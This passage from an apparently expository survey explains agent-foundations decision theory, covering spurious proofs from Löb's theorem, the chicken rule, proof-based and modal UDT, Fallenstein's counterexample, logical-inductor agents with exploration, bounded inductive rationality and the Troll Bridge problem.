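The most extreme search order is that of a program that looks only for a proof of one particular conclusion. cousin_it describes an agent that checks proofs supplied by such a program, Q, and acts on them if they are valid. Action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields 10. Q searches all possible proofs until it finds one of the sentence "taking action 1 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If that sentence is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence is true. So by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, and the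 agent gets 5 instead of 10.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in ignoring natural proofs. Q can argue an agent into anything if the agent accepts every valid argument from Q, so checking arguments for validity gives little protection. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats this as a weakness that an outsider could exploit by showing an agent the right proof, though the agent could equally well find the proof by itself.

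### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed a remedy in 2011, which was for the agent to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) made this rule the first step of an agent that can ask an oracle what PA proves.

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. For every action a, find a value u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest value.

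The first step is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev describes the agent as playing chicken with the universe.

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the rule never applies, and this eliminates the spurious proof. A proof of A = 10 → U = 0 would combine with the genuine A = 10 → U = 10 to give a proof of A ≠ 10, which PA doesn't have. So PA doesn't prove A = 10 → U = 0. The second step finds only the true values, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the ten.

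Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. The program for the world calls the agent's program twice, once to decide whether to put the million in the box and once to see which boxes the agent takes. PA proves from the world program's text that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The chicken rule prevents PA from proving any other values, so the agent one-boxes. The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of it, because the proof already uses the fact that both calls run the same program. By the same argument, two copies of the agent cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

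An outsider who trusts PA can work out that the agent takes the ten, but PA can't prove it. If PA proved A = 10, it would also prove A ≠ 5, and the agent would take the five. The agent is still deterministic, but PA can't prove which option it takes, so PA can't refute the condition of either "if" in the second step.

#### What the rule costs

The first step checks whether a proof of any length exists, which no program can do in general, so Slepnev's agent needs an oracle and can't run without one. An agent with a time limit can use the rule if it searches longer in the first step than in the second. If the second step searches proofs of up to L lines, then a spurious proof and a genuine one, each within L lines, can be combined with a few more lines into a proof of A ≠ 10 that is a little over 2L lines long. If the first step searches that far, any spurious proof short enough for the second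 step to find would already have triggered the rule. PA can still prove which bill this agent takes by tracing the whole computation, but that proof is too long for the agent to find.

The reference entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* lists a 2023 proposal by Christopher King, who had rediscovered the rule. King's agent searches for a proof of A ≠ a and a proof of what a yields side by side, in order of length. If it finds the proof of A ≠ a first, it takes a. So if PA is consistent, any proof of A ≠ a is longer than the shortest proof of what a yields. This stops the agent from deriving an action's value from a proof that it won't take that action. King suggests extending the search for A ≠ a somewhat further for extra safety.

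A spurious proof cannot get around the rule by going through something other than the action if the agent has an oracle. Suppose the agent always pictures a bill before taking it, and PA proves that it will picture only the five and that if it takes the ten, it pictures the ten. Taking the ten then implies a contradiction, from which any value for the ten follows. But the two statements together also prove A ≠ 10, and an agent with an oracle would notice. Such a proof is a problem only for an agent whose first search is too short to combine the two statements.

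Benson-Tilsen also worries that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its source code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. Still, Benson-Tilsen regards the theorem about search orders as some small evidence that an agent which knows all the consequences of its beliefs needs something like the rule. Starting every list with the highest value amounts to the chicken rule, because if PA proved A ≠ a, the agent would store the highest value for a and have every reason to take that action.

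### A version in modal logic

This disguised form is the basis of a simpler agent, which Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call proof-based UDT:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves (A = a → U = o), take a
otherwise take the first action on the list
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that it can prove yields 10. Suppose it considers the five first. PA proves A = 5 → U = 10 only if it proves A ≠ 5. But if the agent found a proof of A = 5 → U = 10, it would take the five, making A ≠ 5 false. So if PA is sound, there is no such proof. The agent then considers the ten, finds a proof that taking it yields 10, and takes it.

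More generally, suppose PA proves A ≠ a for some action a. Then it also proves that a leads to the best outcome, so the agent stops in its first pass, at a or earlier. If PA is sound, the agent can't stop at a, so it stops at an earlier action that provably leads to the best outcome. The agent therefore gets the best outcome whenever PA rules out one of its actions. Harmless spurious proofs are still possible. If the agent considers the ten first, it takes the ten straight away. PA can prove this, and so can also prove A = 5 → U = 10.

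The agent has a neat description in provability logic, a modal logic in which □ means "PA proves that". In the simplest case the action is a sentence A, true if the agent acts and false if it doesn't, and the outcome it wants is a sentence O. Define A by

A ↔ □(A → O).

A appears on both sides, but on the right it is only inside the box, and definitions of that kind always have a solution. Here are the solutions for four choices of O:

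| O is | A turns out | O turns out |
|---|---|---|
| always true | true | true |
| always false | false | false |
| true exactly if A is | true | true |
| true exactly if A is not | false | true |

The agent gets what it wants whenever that is possible. In the last row, A → O is equivalent to "not A", so the agent acts if and only if PA proves that it doesn't act. The agent therefore follows the chicken rule, even though the rule wasn't explicitly added.

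The modal agent does as well as any agent could on a large class of problems. If the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA can prove this, then adding some true axiom to PA makes the agent choose the best action. The axiom can be a list of what each action yields, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds, but a strong enough consistency axiom also works.

The method works when the agent reasons about its own choice, but it can fail badly when the agent reasons about another program's choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. When the procedure evaluates which action would have been best for this program, it returns Med if it checks Med before High. This is because PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, and so also proves that if the program outputs Med, it gets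 3. The chicken rule doesn't help here, because the program outputs Low whatever anyone proves about it.

### Fallenstein's counterexample

The chicken rule guarantees that PA never proves that the agent won't take a particular action, or at least that such a proof does no harm. Fallenstein found a problem in which this guarantee isn't enough. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0.

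The modal agent takes action 2, even though a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. If a program takes action 1 and PA is sound, PA has no proof that the program doesn't take it.

To see why, let C be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not", in symbols A = 1 → □(A ≠ 1).

1. Suppose PA proves C. By the rules of the problem, action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. So PA also proves A = 1 → U = 0.
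2. PA proves A = 2 → U = 5 from the rules alone, so the agent's search never gets further down than the outcome 5. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if it finds a proof of A = 1 → U = 10 or of A = 1 → U = 5.
3. Either of these contradicts A = 1 → U = 0 unless A ≠ 1, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. Hence if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't, which is what C states.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

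If the agent took action 1, then by C, PA would have proved a falsehood. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA doesn't prove A ≠ 1. If it did, it would also prove A = 1 → U = 10. The agent looks for a proof of that statement first, so it would take action 1. The condition under which action 1 yields 0 therefore isn't met. An agent with an explicit chicken rule makes the same mistake.

The mistake comes from how these agents evaluate an action they don't take. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but they are also true of other structures that contain extra, infinitely large numbers. In some of these structures, an infinite number counts as a proof of a sentence that has no real proof. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in all the structures, so the agent in effect values an action by what happens in every structure in which it takes that action. The agent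 takes action 1 only in structures that contain such a fake proof of A ≠ 1, which triggers the chicken rule. Action 1 yields 0 in all of them, so the agent values action 1 based only on what happens when the chicken rule makes it take that action.

In the agent's defence, one that uses a stronger theory than PA escapes this particular problem, although one can write an analogous problem for it. The payoff also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, not just on what the agent does. And no agent does well on every problem, since for any agent there is a problem that pays only agents that act differently from it.

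In Fallenstein's problem, the modal agent gets no warning that something is wrong. It proves exactly one outcome for each action, but one of the two is wrong about what would happen if the agent took that action. By contrast, in a problem where action 1 has a good outcome if PA is consistent and a bad one if it isn't, the agent can't prove what action 1 yields, and the missing proof is at least a sign that its choice may be poor. Troll Bridge, a later puzzle, illustrates a similar point about agents that use probabilities.

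#### Can the length of a proof tell the difference?

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested separating genuine conditionals from spurious ones by how PA proves them, rejecting P → Q if its shortest proof goes through "not P". Slepnev replied that one can make such tests fail by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* raises a more basic difficulty, using a simplified form of Fallenstein's problem. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and action 2 otherwise.

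Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves A = 1 → U = 10. PA can also prove A = 1 by verifying that proof and tracing the agent's program. So PA proves U = 10, and therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so PA is inconsistent and action 1 yields 0. This whole argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 0.

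But PA can't prove A ≠ 1, because A ≠ 1 implies that PA doesn't prove some sentence, which again amounts to PA's consistency. So the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 can't rely on a proof of A ≠ 1 of any length, and a test based on such proofs doesn't reject it. Intuitively, A = 1 → U = 0 is still the wrong thing to believe about action 1, because PA is consistent and its consistency doesn't depend on what the agent does.

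### Later proposals

The most direct way for an agent to avoid proofs about itself is to reason about a different agent. A December 2021 proposal by JoshuaOSHickman, which *Spurious Counterfactuals* also lists, has the agent build a counterfactual copy of itself for each action. Each copy is like the agent except that it returns its assigned action in the present situation. The world's program takes an agent as input, and the original agent searches for proofs of what the program returns for each copy. The copy that takes the five gets 5, and the copy that takes the ten gets 10. The copies don't search for proofs about themselves in that situation, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

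A commenter objected that this is basically causal decision theory, since swapping in a copy is an intervention on the act. The objection seems right, and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem shows why it matters. The world in that problem runs the agent's program in two places, the predictor's simulation and the agent that opens the boxes. If the copy replaces only the agent that opens the boxes, the prediction is the same whichever copy is used, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If it also replaces the predictor's simulation, one-boxing wins, but someone must first mark every place in the world where the agent's program makes a difference, whereas the proof search found those places without help.

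Hickman replied that the aim was only to get very simple decisions right, and accepted that the method gives up some cooperation. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, the opponent might cooperate only with a program whose cooperation depends on the opponent's own. Neither a copy of the agent that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition, so the agent sees the opponent defect against both and defects as well.

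Others have tried changing the logic. In 2020 jessicata modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, where a proof consumes its premises and an action can be a resource the agent uses up. This approach doesn't need an infinite search, and it handles multi-step decisions better. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to the proposal, argues that the five-and-ten problem arises only because people use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if". On this view, the substitution works impressively well but can be expected to fail somewhere, so it isn't hard to find a formalism that avoids this particular failure.

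*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of belief, weaker than the standard ones, in which the derivation of Löb's theorem fails. The derivation uses self-referential sentences and three assumptions about belief: the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it believes them, and it believes everything its logic proves. Standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three assumptions. Several of these logics, including ones that game theorists and computer scientists commonly use, become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added.

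An agent reasoning in such a logic wouldn't go through the five steps that led to taking the five. It would also lose the usual proof that two FairBots cooperate, which relies on the same theorem. PA meets the analogues of all three assumptions, so the weaker logics don't help an agent that uses ordinary arithmetic to reason about its own program.

None of this settles what "if I took the five" should mean to an agent when it is a logical truth that it takes the ten. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible condition a counterpossible. Some are easy to judge. For example, it seems sensible to believe that internet encryption would be at risk if someone found an efficient way to solve all the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if no such method can exist. But in formal logic everything follows from an impossibility, so logic alone doesn't separate the sensible counterpossibles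 from the rest. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that functional decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles and that its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

Demski has been more optimistic, and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the problem as "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics that still had to work out. He had not yet written up the formal results. Benson-Tilsen had earlier suggested giving up the assumption that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply. An agent that is unsure what its own program will output can give each output a positive probability, so it no longer has to treat taking the bill it ends up leaving as impossible.

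## Logical inductors and the need to try unlikely actions

An agent that is unsure what its own program will output needs probabilities for mathematical statements, but standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner that follows the theory must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not computed the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to motivate a weaker standard for probabilities, which an algorithm can meet, and calls an algorithm that meets it a logical inductor.

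### A market in mathematical statements

The standard treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor's probability for a sentence on day n is the price at which it has to buy or sell shares in that sentence that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

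The bettors, or traders, are also programs. Each day a trader receives all the prices so far, including that day's, and buys or sells shares. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make the trader switch from buying heavily to selling heavily.

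A trader's net worth on a given day has one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the sentences proved so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market's prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof is found on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and from then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or refute either one, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every true/false labelling not yet ruled out.

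Any pattern that an efficient program can spot is therefore a chance to profit until the prices reflect it. If a price swung back and forth forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. By day n, the inductor will still give a high probability to the output on input n being 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish running the program. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 tends to 10%.

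Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm merges the traders into one, adding more of them each day and holding each to a budget. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Such prices exist because a trader's orders vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys a share at one price and sells it at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences.

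The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run. For example, one could set every probability to 0 on day 23 and the result would still be a logical inductor.

### A sentence about its own price

Let χₙ be the sentence "the probability of χₙ on day n is below p". Arithmetic can express such sentences through the same kind of self-reference that Gödel used. χₙ is true if its probability on day n is below p, and false otherwise. Its truth therefore depends discontinuously on that probability, and Scriven's contrary person needed the same kind of discontinuous response to defeat every statistical forecast.

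Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probability for χₙ tends to p. Take p = 0.8. If the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on all of them, and a trader that bought a share each time would gain at least 30 cents a share. If the price were 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on all of them, and a trader that sold a share each time would keep at least 90 cents a share. Both traders can reduce their orders gradually as the price approaches 80 cents, so they satisfy the continuity requirement. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so the price must tend to 80 cents.

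The traders lose their advantage when the price is very close to 80 cents. A price of 79.99 cents makes the sentence true and a price of 80.01 cents makes it false, but a continuous trader buys almost the same amount at both prices. The trader gains about 20 cents a share in the first case and loses about 80 in the second, so it breaks even if the sentence is true four times in five. The fraction of true sentences keeps returning to about 0.8, and no efficient method can pick out the true ones in time to profit. Anyone with enough computing power can find out whether χₙ is true by calculating the price to enough decimal places.

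Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that the claim is true, that gives you a reason to think it false, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

### Choosing by conditional expectation

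A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, but it is easy to build an agent that uses one to make them. The agent follows evidential decision theory and calculates the probability of φ given A by dividing the price of "A and φ" by the price of A.

Traders can also bet on conditional probabilities. Let q be the probability of a high payoff given that the agent takes the $10 bill. A trader buys one share in "the agent takes the ten and gets a high payoff" and sells q shares in "the agent takes the ten". Together, the two trades cost nothing. If the agent takes the ten, the trader gains 1 − q if the payoff is high and loses q if it isn't. If the agent takes the five, all these shares are worthless, so the bet is void.

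Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives such an agent the choice between $5 and $10 once a day. The payoff U is 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, and Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n:

```
if Eₙ(U | A = 5) > Eₙ(U | A = 10), take 5
otherwise take 10
```

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking the five instead of learning to take the ten. A single trader starts with most of the money and bets heavily enough to hold the expected payoff of the five near 0.5 and that of the ten near 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are accurate and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A rival that bets on the ten paying 1 is right, but its bets are also void, so it never wins any of the rich trader's money.

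This doesn't violate the standard for logical inductors, because nobody makes a profit. The standard keeps prices close to the truth, but the ratio of two tiny prices can still be badly wrong. If "the agent takes the ten" costs 0.1 cents and "the agent takes the ten and gets 1" costs 0.005 cents, both prices are within a tenth of a cent of the correct value, zero. But their ratio implies only a 5% chance that taking the ten pays 1.

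As with the spurious proof, the agent keeps believing that the ten pays nothing because it acts on that belief. But here the agent has no proof, and Löb's theorem plays no part.

The example relies on a carefully chosen rich trader, so it shows only that the failure is possible. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat defends this kind of worst-case analysis by arguing that the detailed behavior of logical inductors is hard to work out. Eisenstat expects the problems it reveals to be real for very capable agents, but calls this a difficult question.

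Eisenstat also suggests fixing this example by making the prices obey the rules of propositional logic and giving probability 1 to everything already proved. Once there is a proof that taking the ten yields 1, "the agent takes the ten and gets less than 1" must have a price of exactly 0, and the ratio is correct. This helps only if the agent can prove what its actions yield, whereas the logical-inductor approach is meant for problems where the agent can't and has to generalize from experience.

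Another commenter proposed that the inductor always give each action a minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because its bets on the ten are void unless the agent takes the ten.

### Exploration

Garrabrant considers a repair that makes the agent do so now and then. Choose a small number ε and add two clauses to the program:

```
if Pₙ(A = 5) < ε, take 5
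if Pₙ(A = 10) < ε, take 10
otherwise compare the expected payoffs as before
```

Garrabrant compares this to the chicken rule. The chicken rule applies only if the agent proves it won't take an action, whereas exploration applies if the action's probability is low enough. The chicken rule works without the agent ever having to act on it, but exploration helps only if the agent explores.

The result about self-referential sentences shows how often this happens. Suppose the agent would otherwise always take the five. Then it takes the ten exactly when its probability of taking the ten is below ε, so the sentence "the agent takes the ten" behaves like χₙ with p = ε. The sentence's probability tends to ε, and the agent takes the ten on roughly that fraction of days. The agent needs no random number generator, because no efficient trader can predict which days these will be.

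On these days, bets about the ten are settled. The rich trader loses nearly $1 per share and runs out of money if it keeps betting. The expected payoff of the ten then rises to 1, and the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days. With ε = 1%, it averages $9.95 a day instead of $10.

This random exploration loses little only because the worse option is a $5 bill. If one option at every decision were fatal and the agent took it at random 1% of the time, it would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions. According to *Musings on Exploration*, exploring makes sense when an agent believes the action won't lead it into an irreversible trap and what it learns will be worth the temporary loss. Agents built on logical inductors can't make this judgment in the usual set-up, because a trap lowers the payoffs of later rounds and the set-up gives each round its own separate payoff.

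Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration clause applies, and the consequences may depend on which. For example, other agents may find the explored action harder to predict. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times x, where x is the probability its own inductor assigned that day to the agent taking the $5 bill. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same information as the agent.

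Taking the five yields 5 + 100x dollars and taking the ten yields 10 + 100x. The agent can look up x, so conditioning on an action doesn't change its estimate of x, and x is no higher on days when the agent takes the five by exploring. The ten therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent learns to take it. With ε = 1% it averages about $11 a day, while an agent that took the five 99% of the time would average about $104. The agent decides by conditioning, but it makes the choice that causal decision theory recommends.

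The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy the agent's move. Exploratory defections score well because the opponent doesn't predict them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration would remove this difficulty, since exploring the five would then earn the bonus. But Garrabrant shows that an agent facing such a predictor can still fail if it has information the predictor lacks, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose there is no bonus on heads, and on tails the bonus is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the five on heads. If the predictor is accurate, the best policy is to take the five on heads and the ten on tails, for an average of $57.50. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the ten almost every time and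 averages about $10, because there is no bonus on heads, and on tails the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on heads.

An updateless agent would follow the best policy, but Garrabrant didn't know how to build one from a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed starting distribution that the agent could go back to.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use conditional expectations. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems, chooses one option in each, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The paper does not define the rewards the agent would have received from the other options.

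One of their reasons is a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other is worth more, so no deterministic agent can know what both options are worth and choose the better one.

In each round their agent chooses an option and states an estimate of its reward. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational, relative to a given set of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

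- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has evidence against any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. Over these tests, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

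In the choice between $5 and $10, one hypothesis is "take the ten and get 1". An agent that always took the five could estimate no more than 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis would keep promising more. But whenever the agent tested it, the reward would match the promise, so the running total would stay at zero. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and after that it must estimate at least 1. To avoid overestimating, it must get 1 on average, which means taking the ten in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The rich trader's belief about the ten can't persist here, because the agent needs failed tests to keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more.

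The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis "take the safe option and get 1/2" is always correct, so the agent must average at least 1/2. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the safe option almost always.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Every hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one with a terrible record eventually gets another test. But the allowances paid out per round shrink towards zero, so these tests become rare.

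Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always recommends the risky option, while a rival bids 1/2 for the safe one. The first hypothesis receives a total allowance of about 14 over a million rounds and loses at least 1/2 each time it wins, so its allowance covers fewer than 30 tests of the risky option. Exploring with ε = 1% would involve about 10,000 tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several guarantees for agents that meet their conditions with respect to all efficiently computable hypotheses. If the agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least some known amount when chosen, its average reward will be at least that amount. No one can therefore keep extracting money from an agent that can walk away. If an option's rewards look random to any program with the agent's computing power, the agent's average reward will be at least their mean. For example, the agent learns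 to bet on remote binary digits of π when the alternative is a sure payment of less than 1/2.

Two such agents playing each other can settle into cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although each is guaranteed only what it could secure by itself. The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it considers.

The first guarantee also implies that the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, but only if one-boxing pays well every time the agent does it, including when it is only testing a hypothesis. In Garrabrant's version, where the predictor can't foresee exploration, a hypothesis that recommends the five and promises the full bonus would fail its tests, and the agent could go on rejecting it. The auction involves no randomness, so a predictor that can run the agent's whole program would foresee the tests.

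Researchers who study learning from repeated choices often require low regret, meaning that the agent shouldn't do much worse than it would have by following the best available advice. No deterministic agent can achieve this in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, though an agent with an independent source of randomness can. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the requirement because minimizing regret can mean accepting lower rewards. They conjecture that one could use logical inductors that explore pseudorandomly to build agents that meet the paper's conditions.

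Their agent still has to keep testing bad ideas. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for drinking poison, the agent must drink the poison again and again to keep rejecting that hypothesis. Making the tests rare doesn't help if the first one is fatal. Like Garrabrant's agent, this one considers only the current round's reward.

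## Troll Bridge and the agent that proves it should not cross

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent take an action for a reason unrelated to how good the action is. Troll Bridge is a decision problem that penalizes an agent only for acting on such a reason. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives the problem's standard form and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent comes to a bridge with a troll underneath. The agent gets 0 for staying put and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For an agent that reasons by proof, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing because Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that crossing is a good idea.

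```
U:  if A = stay, return 0
    if A = cross and PA is consistent, return 10
    if A = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
```

PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses gets 10. Demski's agent instead uses proof-based decision theory, like the agents in the five-and-ten problem, and takes the action with the best proven payoff. Staying provably yields 0, so in this problem the agent's program comes down to two lines:

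```
A:  if PA proves (A = cross → U = 10), cross
    otherwise stay
```

### The proof

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent's program lets it cross only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. So PA proves both that crossing yields 10 and that it yields −10, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
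4. PA can also verify the proof that made the agent cross and trace the program from there. So PA proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then crossing yields −10, which is what X states. All of this reasoning can take place within PA, so PA proves □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent stays because PA doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10. If it did, the agent would cross safely and X would be false.

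The agent's knowledge of its own code enters at step 3, where the argument infers from the crossing that the proof search must have succeeded. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which uses the same problem with different payoffs, calls this inference "causally backwards" because it reasons from the action to the search that causes it. Someone reasoning causally would cut the link between the two before imagining a different action, but logic has no agreed way to do this. Eisenstat's example was a counterexample to the "trolljecture", a conjecture that the lengths of proofs could show which conditionals to trust. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a revised version of the conjecture.

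The order of the first two steps matters. Demski's write-up first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, which a commenter pointed out isn't valid in general. Supposing the proof first avoids this problem. A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), a simpler account of the problem, worried that the agent would have to assume its own consistency. The seven steps derive an inconsistency from the two suppositions without making that assumption.

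Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure, and to its reasoning as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

One commenter, Stuart, suspected that the result depends on the agent staying by default, but changing the default can make things worse. Take an agent that stays if PA proves X and otherwise crosses. If PA proves X, the agent doesn't cross, which makes X true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, and the agent stays. This ordinary spurious proof would stop the agent from crossing even if there were no troll. For other agents that cross by default, Demski changes the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent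 crosses only because its proof search found nothing.

### Giving the agent probabilities

An agent that weighs risks can decide to cross without a proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks the bridge will blow up with probability q, crossing has an expected utility of 10(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive whenever q is below one half. If an explosion lowered utility by only 0.000001 instead of 10, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent were at least 99.99999% sure of an explosion.

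Demski's probabilistic agent follows evidential decision theory, with a chicken rule for actions of probability zero:

```
if P(cross) = 0, cross
if P(stay) = 0, stay
otherwise take the action with the higher expected payoff,
    and stay if there is a tie
```

The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line makes the agent cross. Demski assumes that the agent gives probability 0 to everything PA refutes, and so probability 1 to everything PA proves.

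Suppose again that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. If P(cross) were positive, the expected payoff conditional on crossing would be −10, and the agent would have stayed, because staying is worth 0. P(cross) must therefore be 0, so the agent crossed because of the first line and the troll blew up the bridge. Thus PA proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. The agent becomes certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays.

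The argument doesn't depend on the agent's prior probability of an explosion, or on how bad an explosion would be, as long as it is worse than staying. In an example from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the agent refuses to cross even though an explosion has a prior probability of 0.0001 and a disutility of 0.0001, while a safe crossing has a utility of 1.

Using probabilities helps with some other problems that come from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies whether agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, but Stuart Armstrong had noted that it isn't one for agents that reason probabilistically. Probabilities don't remove every such obstacle, though, because the Troll Bridge argument still applies to an agent that becomes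 certain of whatever it can prove.

Exploration doesn't help the agent either if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose an agent faces the bridge repeatedly and has proved that crossing in a certain round yields −10. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. The proof then works as before. Demski also claims, without giving the derivation, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then stop when it finds the proof.

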